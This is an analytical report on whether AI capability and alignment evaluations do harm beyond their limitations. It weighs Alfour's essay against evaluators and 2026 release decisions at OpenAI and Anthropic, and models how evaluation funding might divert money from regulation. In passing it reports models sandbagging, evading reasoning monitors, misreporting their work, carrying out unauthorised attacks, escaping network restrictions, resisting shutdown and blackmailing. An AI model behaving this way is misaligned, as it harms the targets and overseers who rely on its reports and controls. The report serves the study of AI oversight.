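# Whether AI capability evaluations have harmful side effects beyond their limitations

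## What AI evaluations are, and how a side effect differs from a limitation

An AI evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers cannot tell from a model's design what it will be able to do, so they train it and then test it. Since 2023, company safety policies and several new public and private institutes have relied on such tests. Most critics say that the tests are incomplete. A smaller group argues that the practice of testing makes the world less safe, for instance because it draws effort away from regulation or gives officials a reason to wait. The two complaints need different evidence, because a test's quality does not determine whether it does harm.

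### Capability and alignment evaluations

A capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American non-profit, tested whether early versions of the model could replicate autonomously by acquiring resources, copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. GPT-4 failed the test. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, used ARC's test as his example in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). He thought it reasonable to judge a capability by behaviour alone, which means setting the model tasks and scoring what it does.

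An alignment evaluation measures whether a model tends to act as its developer intends. Anthropic, for example, publishes a "constitution" of roughly 30,000 words describing the values it wants its Claude models to have. In a March 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI safety, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Neel Nanda and a co-author described a test of how well models follow it. They broke the constitution into 205 testable tenets, then used an automated auditor to hold long conversations with seven models, designed to provoke violations. Claude Sonnet 4, which had no special training on the constitution, had a violation rate of about 15%, compared with 1.9% for the later Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.5 also lacked that training but did much better than Sonnet 4, so other changes in training probably explain part of the fall.

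Hubinger doubted that observing a model's behaviour could answer questions of this second kind. A model may behave well because it has good aims or because it has worked out that someone is watching, and he expected that distinguishing these explanations would require some understanding of how the model works internally.

Developers test their own models before release, and outside evaluators test them too. METR, a Californian non-profit that grew out of ARC's testing team, focuses on what models can do autonomously. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free usage. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims and hides them from its developer. The UK and US governments also have their own testers, the UK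 AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. According to the AI newsletter Transformer, UK AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models were getting better at self-replication, an ability GPT-4 had lacked.

The practice is also changing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the AI agents they use internally, to see whether those agents could start operating outside human control. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) called periodic assessment of a whole company "much more promising" for misalignment risk than the current standard of assessing a single model at its public release. An objection to testing at release may therefore not apply to future evaluations.

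### How a result is supposed to lead to action

A test result is only information. Developers have tried to tie results to decisions about safeguards or pauses through published policies called frontier safety frameworks. Early versions were called responsible scaling policies. Painter (2025), then METR's policy director, described them as conditional red lines in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as substantial help with a cyberattack, sets a threshold for it, and tests its models as they grow. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must have stronger security or safety measures in place; otherwise, development continues until the next test. *The limits of black box evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found the same structure in Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and OpenAI's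 Preparedness Framework. It added that by far the most common tests are "black-box" ones, in which the tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs.

Such a scheme depends on the test being right when it finds nothing, because the developer then carries on. Much of the technical criticism of evaluations concerns how little one can conclude from such a result.

### The criticism that tests are limited

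A limitation is something an evaluation fails to show or do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, set out the limitations more systematically than most. Their verdict on testing is milder than one might expect, given that both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its pessimism about advanced AI.

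When a model completes a task, the tester knows that it can do at least that much, but when the model fails, the tester knows only that it failed with these prompts and tools. Bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and nobody has a principled way to tell when it is complete. A model's true ability is its highest score under any possible elicitation method, including methods that nobody has invented, so the score from any single test is only a lower bound.

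The gap can be large. In CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws called buffer overflows. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the surrounding software and tools through which a model acts, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart think the problem can be solved in principle for misuse by people. Evaluators need to find only what an attacker could get a model to do, rather than everything it could do. They might manage that if they had advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training, and if nobody could steal the model. Barnett and Thiergart do not think current testing meets those conditions.

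Forecasting is harder. Several frameworks assume a "safety buffer", meaning that an easier precursor ability will show up in tests well before the dangerous one does. This assumption is explicit in Anthropic's first policy and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, and implicit in OpenAI's. It could fail if the dangerous ability follows the precursor before the next test, or if a single improvement produces both at once.

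On their account, the hardest case is a model with bad aims of its own. It might use abilities that no evaluator managed to elicit, or recognise the test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators can set traps in which a model could misbehave, apparently unobserved. Misbehaviour in a trap shows that something is wrong with the model, but good behaviour shows very little.

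Barnett and Thiergart recommend more testing but less reliance on the results. They write that "we should continue doing evaluations" and want outside auditors to have the same access as a developer's own staff. They also want red lines set well below the level at which a model would become dangerous. If a model crosses one, they would have the developer halt development at least until it can make a principled case for safety. They think results can be politically useful too, since a worrying result gives people who disagree a shared reference point and can build support for restrictions.

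Other critics of the methods also discuss only limitations. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reported on a review of 445 evaluations by a team that included researchers from UK AISI and Oxford. The team found vague concepts, weak scoring and claims that went beyond the evidence. In its own paper on scheming tests, UK AISI called for stricter methods and said investigation should continue because the risk is serious.

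### Side effects and the counterfactual test

In this report, a side effect is a change that the practice of evaluation causes, apart from the information it yields. A harm counts as a side effect if it would not have occurred had nobody run evaluations, since evaluation was then among its causes. If the harm would have occurred anyway, it reflects a limitation, because evaluation failed to prevent the harm but did not cause it. Four cases show how to apply this test and where it gets difficult.

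A missed capability is only a limitation. Someone might test GPT-4 Turbo, get a score of 5%, and miss an ability that better scaffolding would have revealed. Without the test, the model would have had the same ability, and outsiders would have known even less about it. Better elicitation would fix this.

Suppose a minister drops an AI safety bill and cites an evaluation that found no dangerous capability in the tested model. Dropping the bill is a side effect of the evaluation only if the result influenced the decision. The minister's speech is evidence that it did, but not proof, because politicians often give reasons in public that played little part in their decisions. A minister who feared losing investment might have dropped the bill anyway and cited something else. The test may also have been accurate. If the model was harmless and the bill was meant for its successors, better testing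 would not have saved the bill.

A company's decision to release a model can involve both a limitation and a side effect of testing. For example, a company might test a model, find nothing, and release it, and people might then be harmed through an ability the test missed. Missing the ability is a limitation, since a better test would have caught it. Whether testing also contributed to the harm depends on whether the company relied on the result. If it would have released the model untested, because a rival was about to launch, then testing made no difference. If it would otherwise have held the model back or restricted access, then the clean result helped cause the harm. This is called false assurance, which means more confidence in a system's safety than the test results justify. Barnett and Thiergart come close to this idea when they warn policymakers against a "false sense of security".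 Their criticism could become the stronger charge that evaluations have harmful side effects, but they treat false assurance as a risk that rules can manage by requiring other safety measures as well.

In the last case, nobody makes a mistake. A foundation gives a million dollars to a testing organisation instead of a campaign for a law. The tests may be excellent, and the loss, if there is one, is the campaign that did not happen, which economists would call an opportunity cost. To show that there was a loss, one has to know where the money would have gone otherwise, because if the foundation's second choice was laboratory research, no campaign lost anything. One also has to believe that the campaign would have done more good than the tests.

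There is little hard evidence about funders' motives. The forum post *What's the deal with evals* described funders as "particularly enchanted with evals", but presented this as an impression and invited corrections. The writer's best guess was that funders value good measurement because it lets people show policymakers that a warning sign is real. A funder who thinks this way sees testing as a contribution to regulation, so the money spent on it is not clearly diverted from the campaign for regulation.

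The counterfactual question also has weaknesses. Nobody can observe the world without evaluations, so any answer has to rely on comparisons, such as places or periods with more and less testing, or experiments in other fields. The answer may also depend on scale. "Had nobody run evaluations" concerns the whole practice since 2023, while a funder deciding on next year's grants needs to know what slightly more or less testing would do. And a world without evaluations would lack their benefits too, including any warnings that led people to act, so a side effect can be serious even if the practice as a whole does more good than harm.

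### The essay of March 2026

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* makes the stronger charge most fully. It appeared on LessWrong on 12 March 2026 under two names, PranavG and Gabriel Alfour, but is written in the first person singular. The "I" is almost certainly Alfour, because the writer refers to an earlier article about "The Spectre" as his own, and that article appeared in February under Alfour's name alone. PranavG's contribution is unclear. The writer advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding regulation of AI.

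Alfour co-founded Conjecture, a London AI company. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) introduced himself as the originator of ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, a programme of telling lawmakers directly about the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. By his count, it had reached more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and 112 of them had backed the campaign. He has a stake in the comparison he draws, because the March essay urges people who fund or work on evaluations to consider moving their money and time, and offers ControlAI as an alternative.

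Parts of Alfour's argument are older. LessWrong's *AI Evaluations* index lists a post from April 2023 whose title already called for companies to prove their models safe instead of leaving auditors to prove them dangerous. That was a month after the results of ARC's test of GPT-4 became public. Alfour added the conclusion that evaluation does net harm. He wrote that it should receive no further investment, and he thought it plausible that it should stop altogether. His targets were METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI, and he made three claims about them.

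- Evaluations make sense only where regulation forces developers to act on the results; no such regulation exists, and evaluations crowd out the effort to pass it.
- Evaluators start from the assumption that developers may proceed until a third party shows a particular system to be dangerous, which puts on the public a burden of proof that belongs to the developers.
- Evaluation organisations present themselves as independent while they depend on developers for access and share staff and social circles with them, and so they lend the developers a credibility that the arrangement does not justify.

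## Whether test results change anything without a law behind them

Alfour argues that evaluation wastes effort because tests reduce risk only where the law makes developers act on the results. If he is right, money spent on testing without such a law produces information that developers can ignore.

Somebody clearly has to act on a bad result, by holding the model back, fixing it or preparing for it. Several companies had bad results in 2026, and how they responded is evidence of whether companies act only when the law compels them.

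### Apollo Research's theory of change

Alfour took his premise from Apollo Research, one of the organisations he criticised. Its *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) explained how it expected its work to reduce catastrophic risk. Most directly, a test could reveal a dangerous or misaligned system before a company released it or gave it access to powerful tools. Tests could also help research by letting a developer notice that its alignment method had failed and try again, when it might otherwise discover the failure only after a released system caused a disaster. Finally, a vivid demonstration, such as a model with superhuman hacking ability, might persuade officials to propose regulation or to slow AI progress generally.

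Apollo then listed eight assumptions behind this plan. If they were wrong, it warned, auditing might not be a good use of additional talent and time. Two of them concern the law:

- *Regulations demand external, independent audits.* Apollo saw general goodwill towards audits inside the leading companies in 2023, but it expected friction once models became both more profitable and riskier. Companies that could choose their own auditors would drive down the cost of audits, and safety with it.
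- *Regulations demand actions following concerning evaluations.* If auditors' recommendations do not lead to safety improvements, Apollo Research wrote, "there is not much point in doing audits". It wanted particular results to trigger particular interventions.

Apollo also acknowledged that auditors could, at the time, only make recommendations, which the companies were free to ignore.

Alfour answered both assumptions by saying that no such regulation exists. That is a serious problem for Apollo's plan, but Apollo had offered the assumptions as a prediction, and it expected regulators to gain enforcement powers in the long run. It also hoped that demonstrations would help bring about regulation, so a period of testing without a law is part of its plan. Readers who replied to Alfour on LessWrong made a related point, that lawmakers struggle to require tests that nobody has worked out how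 to run. They also named existing laws, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. A funder who accepts this reply still has to decide how long to wait, because tests that prepare for a law lose much of their value if the law never comes.

### GPT-6 Astra: delayed and restricted

In March 2026, Alfour supported his premise by writing that, as far as he knew, outside evaluation had never forced a company to do anything. He also believed that no model had ever been "blocked, postponed or constrained before deployment". Read literally, the second claim also covers a company holding back its own model after its own tests, and by September OpenAI had publicly done that.

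The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier safety policy, has two thresholds for cyber ability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. If a model is Critical, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

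On 7 August 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its upcoming model Astra. It slowed development, expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser.

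OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. A limited set of organisations received it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers received the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI had therefore delayed the model by some weeks and restricted it, but had not stopped its release.

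OpenAI was under other pressures besides the tests. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and kept one large training run on hold until 28 August. So some of the delay would probably have happened even if nobody had measured Astra's cyber ability. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and the Trump administration was designing a process for evaluating models before release, so the company had reasons to look careful. But these pressures do not explain why OpenAI restricted the cyber features in particular. The most likely reason for that restriction is the tests, which had measured Astra's cyber ability.

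Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. So Alfour may have been right about cyber risk when he wrote, but no longer right five months later.

OpenAI also made some consequences of testing more automatic. It introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation for Astra and similar models before internal use, so a bad result can keep the company's own staff from using a model. Apollo had wanted the law to tie actions to test results in this way. A company rule can achieve some of what a law would, but the company can change the rule and judges for itself whether a model has passed.

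OpenAI had the same freedom over Astra. It wrote the Critical threshold, ran the tests and decided its safeguards were good enough for release. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, another model at the Critical level, to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to developers. Terra cost developers half as much as its predecessor and kept the protections built for Astra, Help Net Security reported. The framework arguably worked as intended, since its purpose was to get safeguards in place before release. Still, less than two months after OpenAI first used its highest cyber rating, it was selling a model with that rating as a cheap product for routine work such as processing invoices.

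### GPT-6.1 Astra: stopped before release

At the end of September OpenAI went further and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It had problems staying within its authorised tasks and telling users accurately what it had done. In internal tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It had improved at finishing difficult tasks. Jain said it was hard to balance persistence with staying within limits, Digital Trends reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

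OpenAI's reported cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case in 2026 of test results stopping a release. The decisive tests were alignment evaluations, which measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do. OpenAI still planned to use the same base model in later versions of GPT-6, after finding the cause of the problems and training the model to behave better, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

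Public pressure on OpenAI was intense that month. Its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare system, among other targets, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. On 20 September an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint noted that this agent was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models in response. Launching a model known to exceed its instructions would have been risky for the business as well as the public.

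OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers do not want an agent that misreports its work. The case shows that a company can act on a bad alignment result without a legal order, but it is weaker evidence that a company would do so if that meant withholding a product its customers wanted.

The next Astra release makes the standard harder to judge. OpenAI published its report on testing the new models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. According to the passages thezvi quotes from it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, so its good results deserve less trust.

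Accurate reporting was one of the two areas in which the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in a related respect. The decline may have been much smaller than GPT-6.1 Astra's, but the quoted comparisons don't include that model, so they don't show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or accepted more of it. Outsiders could have checked if the law had set the threshold or OpenAI had published a numerical one beforehand.

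### Claude Mythos: released with more caution

Anthropic also restricted its Mythos models but still brought a version to market. In June 2026, a few months after Claude Mythos Preview, it released what Axios called a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release.

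Concern about Mythos's cyber ability makes it plausible that tests influenced the decision. But Penn's remark fits equally well with a general policy of caution or a wish to avoid blame for a customer's attack. This makes it weaker evidence than the Astra decision, where OpenAI named the threshold and the results that led it to act.

### What followed from outside tests

OpenAI cited its own assessments as the reason for both Astra decisions. Alfour, however, criticises outside evaluators, and one of them, UK AISI, also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, it looked for unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6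 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests. In some runs, Astra reasoned that an action was out of bounds and then took it anyway.

UK AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model might have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. The runs therefore do not show how often the public version would attack anyone, but UK AISI still counted them as failures to follow instructions.

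OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about three weeks before UK AISI's figures became public in late September, and neither Eastern Eye nor Mint reported any change to the model's availability in response. Both mentioned the finding when they covered the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but Jain attributed that cancellation to OpenAI's internal tests. Outside testers may have had some influence in private. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research, so the company had at least some outside results at launch. It had also added monitoring to stop unauthorised actions, which it could cite in response to tests run without safeguards.

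Alfour's narrower claim that outside tests do not force companies to do anything fits this episode well. A government institute found a large increase in unauthorised attacks, and the developer was still free to decide what the finding meant for its product.

A later UK AISI test had a more visible effect, though on government advice rather than on the developer. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network it expected no model released in 2026 to defeat. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and a typical run cost $168. The tested version lacked the public version's guardrails. In response, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

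This shows that test results can also reduce harm by warning potential victims, which requires no new law. The premise is therefore too narrow if it means that only the developer's response matters. The benefit of a warning depends on whether organisations follow the advice, which the centre's deputy technology chief conceded was more urgent but not new. Warnings also help much more against cyberattacks than against human extinction, the danger that most concerns Alfour, because measures such as replacing old computers would not protect against it.

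### A pledge withdrawn, and a pause without one

Companies that act voluntarily can also change their minds. Anthropic once promised to pause training powerful models if their abilities exceeded its ability to control them, but version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, dropped that promise. The company's reason, as quoted by Axios, was that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to add safety measures while others continued without strong protections.

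The argument is somewhat persuasive, since a pause by a careful company may let a careless one take the lead. But it also explains why voluntary commitments are fragile, since the promise was meant to withstand the same competition that discourages a pause. A law that applied to every competitor would remove much of the problem, at least within one country. This change is the most direct evidence from 2026 for Alfour's premise, because it removed a rule linking dangerous results to action before anyone had seen whether the rule would be followed.

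In August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it to continue, according to Axios. Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company was responding to two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions, rather than to a test score.

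A closer example came on 30 November, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay to the release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which carried a CNN report, instead described a six-week delay to the early training of the next model, which Anthropic moved from November to January. In that account, Amodei called the training delay proactive and said that no particular safety risk had caused it.

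The pause in releases is an example of an assessment leading to action, because it followed a judgement that existing safeguards were inadequate. The training delay, on CNN's account, was a precaution that Anthropic might have taken without any worrying result. The company had updated both Mythos and Fable in recent months, so it had not stopped releasing models altogether.

Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and Amodei described the delays as costly, so a wish to please investors does not obviously explain them. Politics may have played a part, as voters had shown their anger at AI in the midterm elections earlier that month. Amodei also hoped to nudge rivals towards a larger halt. But Johnson reported that Amodei suggested Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it. Much the same reservation had led the company to drop its pledge in February.

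Some employees also doubted that voluntary restraint would last. Business Today's *Stop training new models* summarised an Axios report based on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some staff feared that executives would put commercial interests ahead of safety, and some thought the companies should stop training new models. OpenAI said it had added safety requirements that could slow future releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a commercial cost, but both statements leave the decision to the companies.

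Anthropic had by then given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. This could make outside findings better informed and harder to dismiss, but it did not give these organisations the power to stop a release. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, suggested that new legislation could let a federal centre for AI standards decide when a training pause was warranted. He also called for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He was asking Congress for something close to what Apollo had assumed in its publication three years earlier.

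## Whether evaluation draws money, people and attention away from regulation

A law that makes testing mandatory needs people to draft it and campaign for it, and Alfour thinks evaluation has taken the money and people who could have been doing so. His argument has three premises:

- Evaluation absorbs money and skilled people, both of which are scarce.
- Much of that money and many of those people would otherwise have gone to work for regulation.
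- Work for regulation would have reduced the risk from AI by more than the evaluations did.

Alfour argues at length for the third premise. He asserts the second without estimating how much money or how many people would have moved.

Evaluation could divert resources from regulation in two senses. One is opportunity cost, which every activity has, and people don't usually accuse a charity of diverting funds just because its donors could have given elsewhere. The more serious charge is that evaluators changed someone else's plans, for instance by persuading a donor who was about to back a campaign that testing was the better route. Alfour wrote that evaluators' incentives sometimes put them on the companies' side against regulation, but he gave no case of an evaluator opposing a law. The evidence for diversion therefore mostly concerns opportunity cost.

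### When diversion causes a net loss

Let *e* be the risk reduction that a dollar of evaluation buys, and *r* the risk reduction that a dollar of work for regulation buys. Let *s* be the share of evaluation spending that would have gone to work for regulation if there had been no evaluation. Without evaluation, each dollar would have bought *s* × *r* through regulation. Evaluation therefore causes a net loss if

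*s* × *r* > *e*.

Suppose that regulation work is three times as valuable per dollar as evaluation (*r* = 3*e*) and that a fifth of the money would otherwise have gone to it (*s* = 0.2). Then *s* × *r* is 0.6*e*, which is less than *e*, so there is no loss even though regulation is the better use of money. There is a loss once *s* exceeds one third. At *s* = 0.5, the forgone regulation work is worth 1.5*e*. If *s* stays at 0.2, regulation work has to be more than five times as valuable as evaluation for there to be a loss.

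The condition favors evaluation because it assumes the rest of the money would have achieved nothing. If the other 80 cents had gone to safety research half as valuable as evaluation, they would have produced another 0.4*e*, and the gain and loss in the example would be equal.

The condition also shows how much Alfour's argument depends on his view that tests achieve little without a law. If *e* is close to zero, even a tiny *s* causes a loss. The delays and restrictions of 2026 suggest that the value of testing as a whole is well above zero. But OpenAI attributed its decisions to its own tests, so the value of outside testing, which Alfour wants people to stop funding, is less certain.

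A donor choosing between the two faces an easier question. If she would otherwise give the money to a campaign, *s* is 1 for her donation, and she should give to the campaign instead whenever *r* is greater than *e*. Alfour could therefore be right to tell such donors to move their money even if evaluation as a whole has diverted very little from regulation.

### Who pays for evaluation

The value of *s* depends heavily on who is paying. The British government's UK AISI reports £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, though it also researches solutions and gives grants, so not all of the money pays for tests. Its American counterpart gets $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million, without specifying over what period (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious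 plan for AI*, 2026).

Hardly any of this money would have gone to advocacy, because governments do not normally pay campaigners to lobby them. The same package contained £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that looks for software vulnerabilities and £60 million for cyber defence. Without UK AISI, ministers would more likely have spent the £120 million on similar programmes. They could also have funded a regulator or a team to draft a bill, and in that case funding UK AISI would have been a real loss to regulation. But drafting a bill costs little next to £66 million a year, and bills usually lack parliamentary time and political will rather than money.

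Private investors also pay for testing. Irregular (2025), which tests models' cyber abilities for developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, raised $80 million in a round led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint. Investors looking for a return would not have given that money to a campaign, so *s* is practically zero here too. Apollo Research (2026) has also become more commercial. It cited fast-growing market demand for its research and evaluations when it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It also planned to build products, starting with software for monitoring AI agents.

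Commercial testing does partly support Alfour on another point. A charity adds little by funding a test that a developer would have paid a company to run anyway, which lowers *e* for charitable money.

Diversion from regulation is most plausible in philanthropic funding. METR had around 35 employees in 2026 and secured commitments of about $71 million over six months, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. That is a lot for an organisation of its size. METR had estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* that each of its three main workstreams could use about $5 million in 2026.

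Some of the donors METR lists, including Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, support work on catastrophic risks and could easily have funded a campaign for regulation instead. But METR's first large grant came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED that supports work in many fields, so without METR some of that money might have gone to other fields. METR received about $17 million of the roughly $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND, according to PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*, an AI-generated summary of METR's announcement. UK AISI is also a METR donor, so adding up the two organisations' budgets would count some money twice. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which leaves that money available to others.

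Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, gave Apollo Research its startup grant. *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* lists the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so without Apollo the money would probably still have gone to AI safety. It is harder to say whether it would have gone to regulation. Open Philanthropy put around $12 million into technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to an analysis in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, but that category is wider than evaluation. Even an exact comparison of evaluation grants with policy grants would show only how a funder divided its money, not how it would have divided it if there were no evaluators.

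Alfour recommends ControlAI, the protest movement PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but their budgets have the same weakness as evidence for *s*. A small campaign budget could mean that evaluators reached the donors first, or that the donors never liked campaigns. Budgets are more directly relevant to *r*, since a small group may have good uses for its next million or may struggle to spend it well.

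Funders' motives would be better evidence. If funders like evaluation because it produces something concrete, while a policy grant may produce no policy, they would otherwise probably have funded other measurable research, and *s* is low. If they see evaluation as a way to bring about regulation, they would more likely have funded another way to do that, and *s* is high. The proposals they ranked just below the evaluation grants they made would be the most useful evidence.

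Whether evaluation funding causes a net loss can depend on who provides it. Suppose governments and investors provide 80% of evaluation money, none of which would have gone to regulation work, and philanthropists provide the other 20%, half of which would have. Then *s* is 0.1 overall, and there is a net loss only if regulation work is more than ten times as valuable as evaluation. For the philanthropic money alone, *s* is 0.5, and there is a net loss if regulation work is more than twice as valuable.

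### Whether evaluators would have become campaigners

Evaluation organisations may be shorter of people than of money. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite having raised substantial funds, and its job advertisements offered up to $503,000 a year, Business Standard reported. Closer access to developers also takes more staff time. In November 2026 Apollo Research described a pilot in which six evaluators spent four months working with OpenAI, or two person-years at a single company.

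The usual reply to Alfour is that technical staff cannot simply switch to campaigning. Apollo Research has advertised for engineers to run tests every couple of weeks, and for software developers to build its internal tools. People with those skills can easily find work at AI companies, and few have experience persuading legislators. Alfour's own examples fit this reply, because none of the people he cited left Apollo to campaign for a law. To show that evaluators are too close to the industry, he pointed out that two of Apollo's co-founders had left for Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of models, and that another employee had gone to Google DeepMind.

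Temperament may matter as much as skill in determining who would campaign for regulation. A reader who replied to Alfour suggested that people like evaluation because it seems cooperative, whereas advocacy can cause conflict and polarisation. The reader meant this as a criticism, but people who dislike conflict would probably not have become campaigners even without evaluation.

The reply is weaker for staff with a policy background. GovAI (2025), a research organisation that trains people for careers in AI governance, reported that its alumni had joined both the US Senate and UK AISI that year, so legislatures and evaluators recruit some of the same people. UK AISI also has policy and strategy teams whose members have worked in the prime minister's office and in national security, and who could have been writing legislation instead. A campaign may also need only a few technical experts to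 brief lawmakers, so losing even a handful could hurt it disproportionately.

However, some evaluators already work on policy. Apollo Research has a governance team that develops policy responses to the loss of control over AI, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), and METR has a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office. The salaries of both organizations' staff count as evaluation spending, but at least part of their work serves regulation.

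### Whether a dollar of campaigning buys more

Even with a reliable figure for *s*, one would need to compare *r* with *e*. Alfour's best evidence for a high *r* is ControlAI's record of winning support from British lawmakers. Turning that record into a value per dollar requires knowing what the campaign cost, how much each supporter raises the chance of a binding law, and how much such a law would reduce the risk. The cost can be calculated, but the other two figures are guesses. Lawmakers who agree to a briefing may also be more sympathetic than the rest, in which case the next hundred would be harder to win.

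Alfour advises ControlAI and recommends it to funders, so he has an interest in a high estimate of *r*, though he disclosed his role and also recommended other groups. Evaluators have the same kind of interest in a high estimate of *e*. Either side's confidence is weak evidence unless it is backed by figures that an outsider could check.

Campaigns also use test results, so evaluation and campaigning compete less than the formula implies. Alfour wrote that ControlAI now rarely mentions evaluation organisations and instead tends to cite a report by Palisade, a research group, on models resisting shutdown, and Anthropic's finding that models would resort to blackmail. Both results came from tests of how models behave, so they are evaluations too. He considers the experts' public warning about extinction more useful than any such result. Still, if such tests help campaigns at all, part of the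 value of evaluation comes through regulation, and cutting all evaluation would make campaigning harder.

### Attention, and Richard Ngo's four criteria

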